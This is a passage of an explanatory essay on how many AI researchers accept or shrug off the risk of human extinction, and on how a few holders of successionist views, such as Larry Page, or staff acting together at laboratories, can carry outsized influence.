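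People who think AI might kill everyone can keep building it without approving of that outcome. *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* lists seven reasons they might stay. Researchers may think that their own project is harmless, that AGI is still a long way off, or that it is coming anyway and will go better if they take part. Some are devoted to science for its own sake. Others believe that the benefits outweigh the danger, or that AI will reduce other threats to humanity. Only the seventh reason, that AGI would be worth having even if it caused human extinction, is successionist. The list doesn't include how many researchers hold each view, so the last reason could apply to a handful of people or to hundreds. According to Qureshi, Sun heard a similar mixture of views in long off-the-record interviews at the leading laboratories, including a wish to build a worthy successor,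 optimism about humanity, and a sense that nobody can stop the technology.

Testimony of this kind depends heavily on which group it comes from. When about 60 people at a gathering of AI safety specialists estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, their median answer was 25 per cent, several times the medians in the AI Impacts survey. Coxon worked at two companies whose founders often talk about catastrophe, whereas a researcher who works on crop forecasts in Nairobi may never have discussed it.

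### Few believers can have a lot of power

The share of people who hold a view can be very different from the share of money and power behind it. In a Wall Street Journal essay, David A. Price called people who don't mind if AI pushes humanity aside "cheerful apocalyptics." Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes Price's surprise at meeting this third kind of person, distinct from the optimists who think AI will stay obedient and the pessimists who want to stop it. In an extract on Slashdot, Price calls their view "a niche position in the AI world" but says its "influential believers" include Larry Page.

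Page's case shows how far apart the two shares can be. Google's parent company employs about 190,000 people, so his answer would barely change the results of a staff survey. But he and his co-founder Sergey Brin own special stock that gives them about half of the shareholder votes between them. If the accounts of Page's quarrel with Musk are accurate, one of the two people with the most formal power over the company thinks digital minds are the natural next step in evolution. He gave up day-to-day management in 2019, and there is no public evidence that he has used his votes to pursue that outcome.

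People can also gain influence by reaching a large audience. Torres reproduces Musk's post about the "biological bootloader" with a counter showing 5.61 million views, more than a thousand times the number of people in the UCL analysis. About 20,000 accounts had liked it. Many more people have therefore come across the idea than will ever read a survey of AI researchers' views. But the likes don't measure support for successionism, since people also like posts because they are funny or because Musk wrote them, and readers disagree about what this one meant.

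In the UCL survey, a majority of researchers agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Two thirds thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, and only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. Companies have trained their models on vast amounts of such material anyway. They don't need academics' consent, and majority opinion among academics evidently has little effect on them.

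Employees have more leverage, because a laboratory can't easily replace them all at once. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading laboratories asked the government for the means to pace development. They were a smaller share of a larger workforce, but their chief executives endorsed the same idea two months later. The views of a few thousand laboratory staff may therefore matter more to the course of AI than those of the other 160,000 authors on the UCL list, but surveys have covered laboratory staff least.
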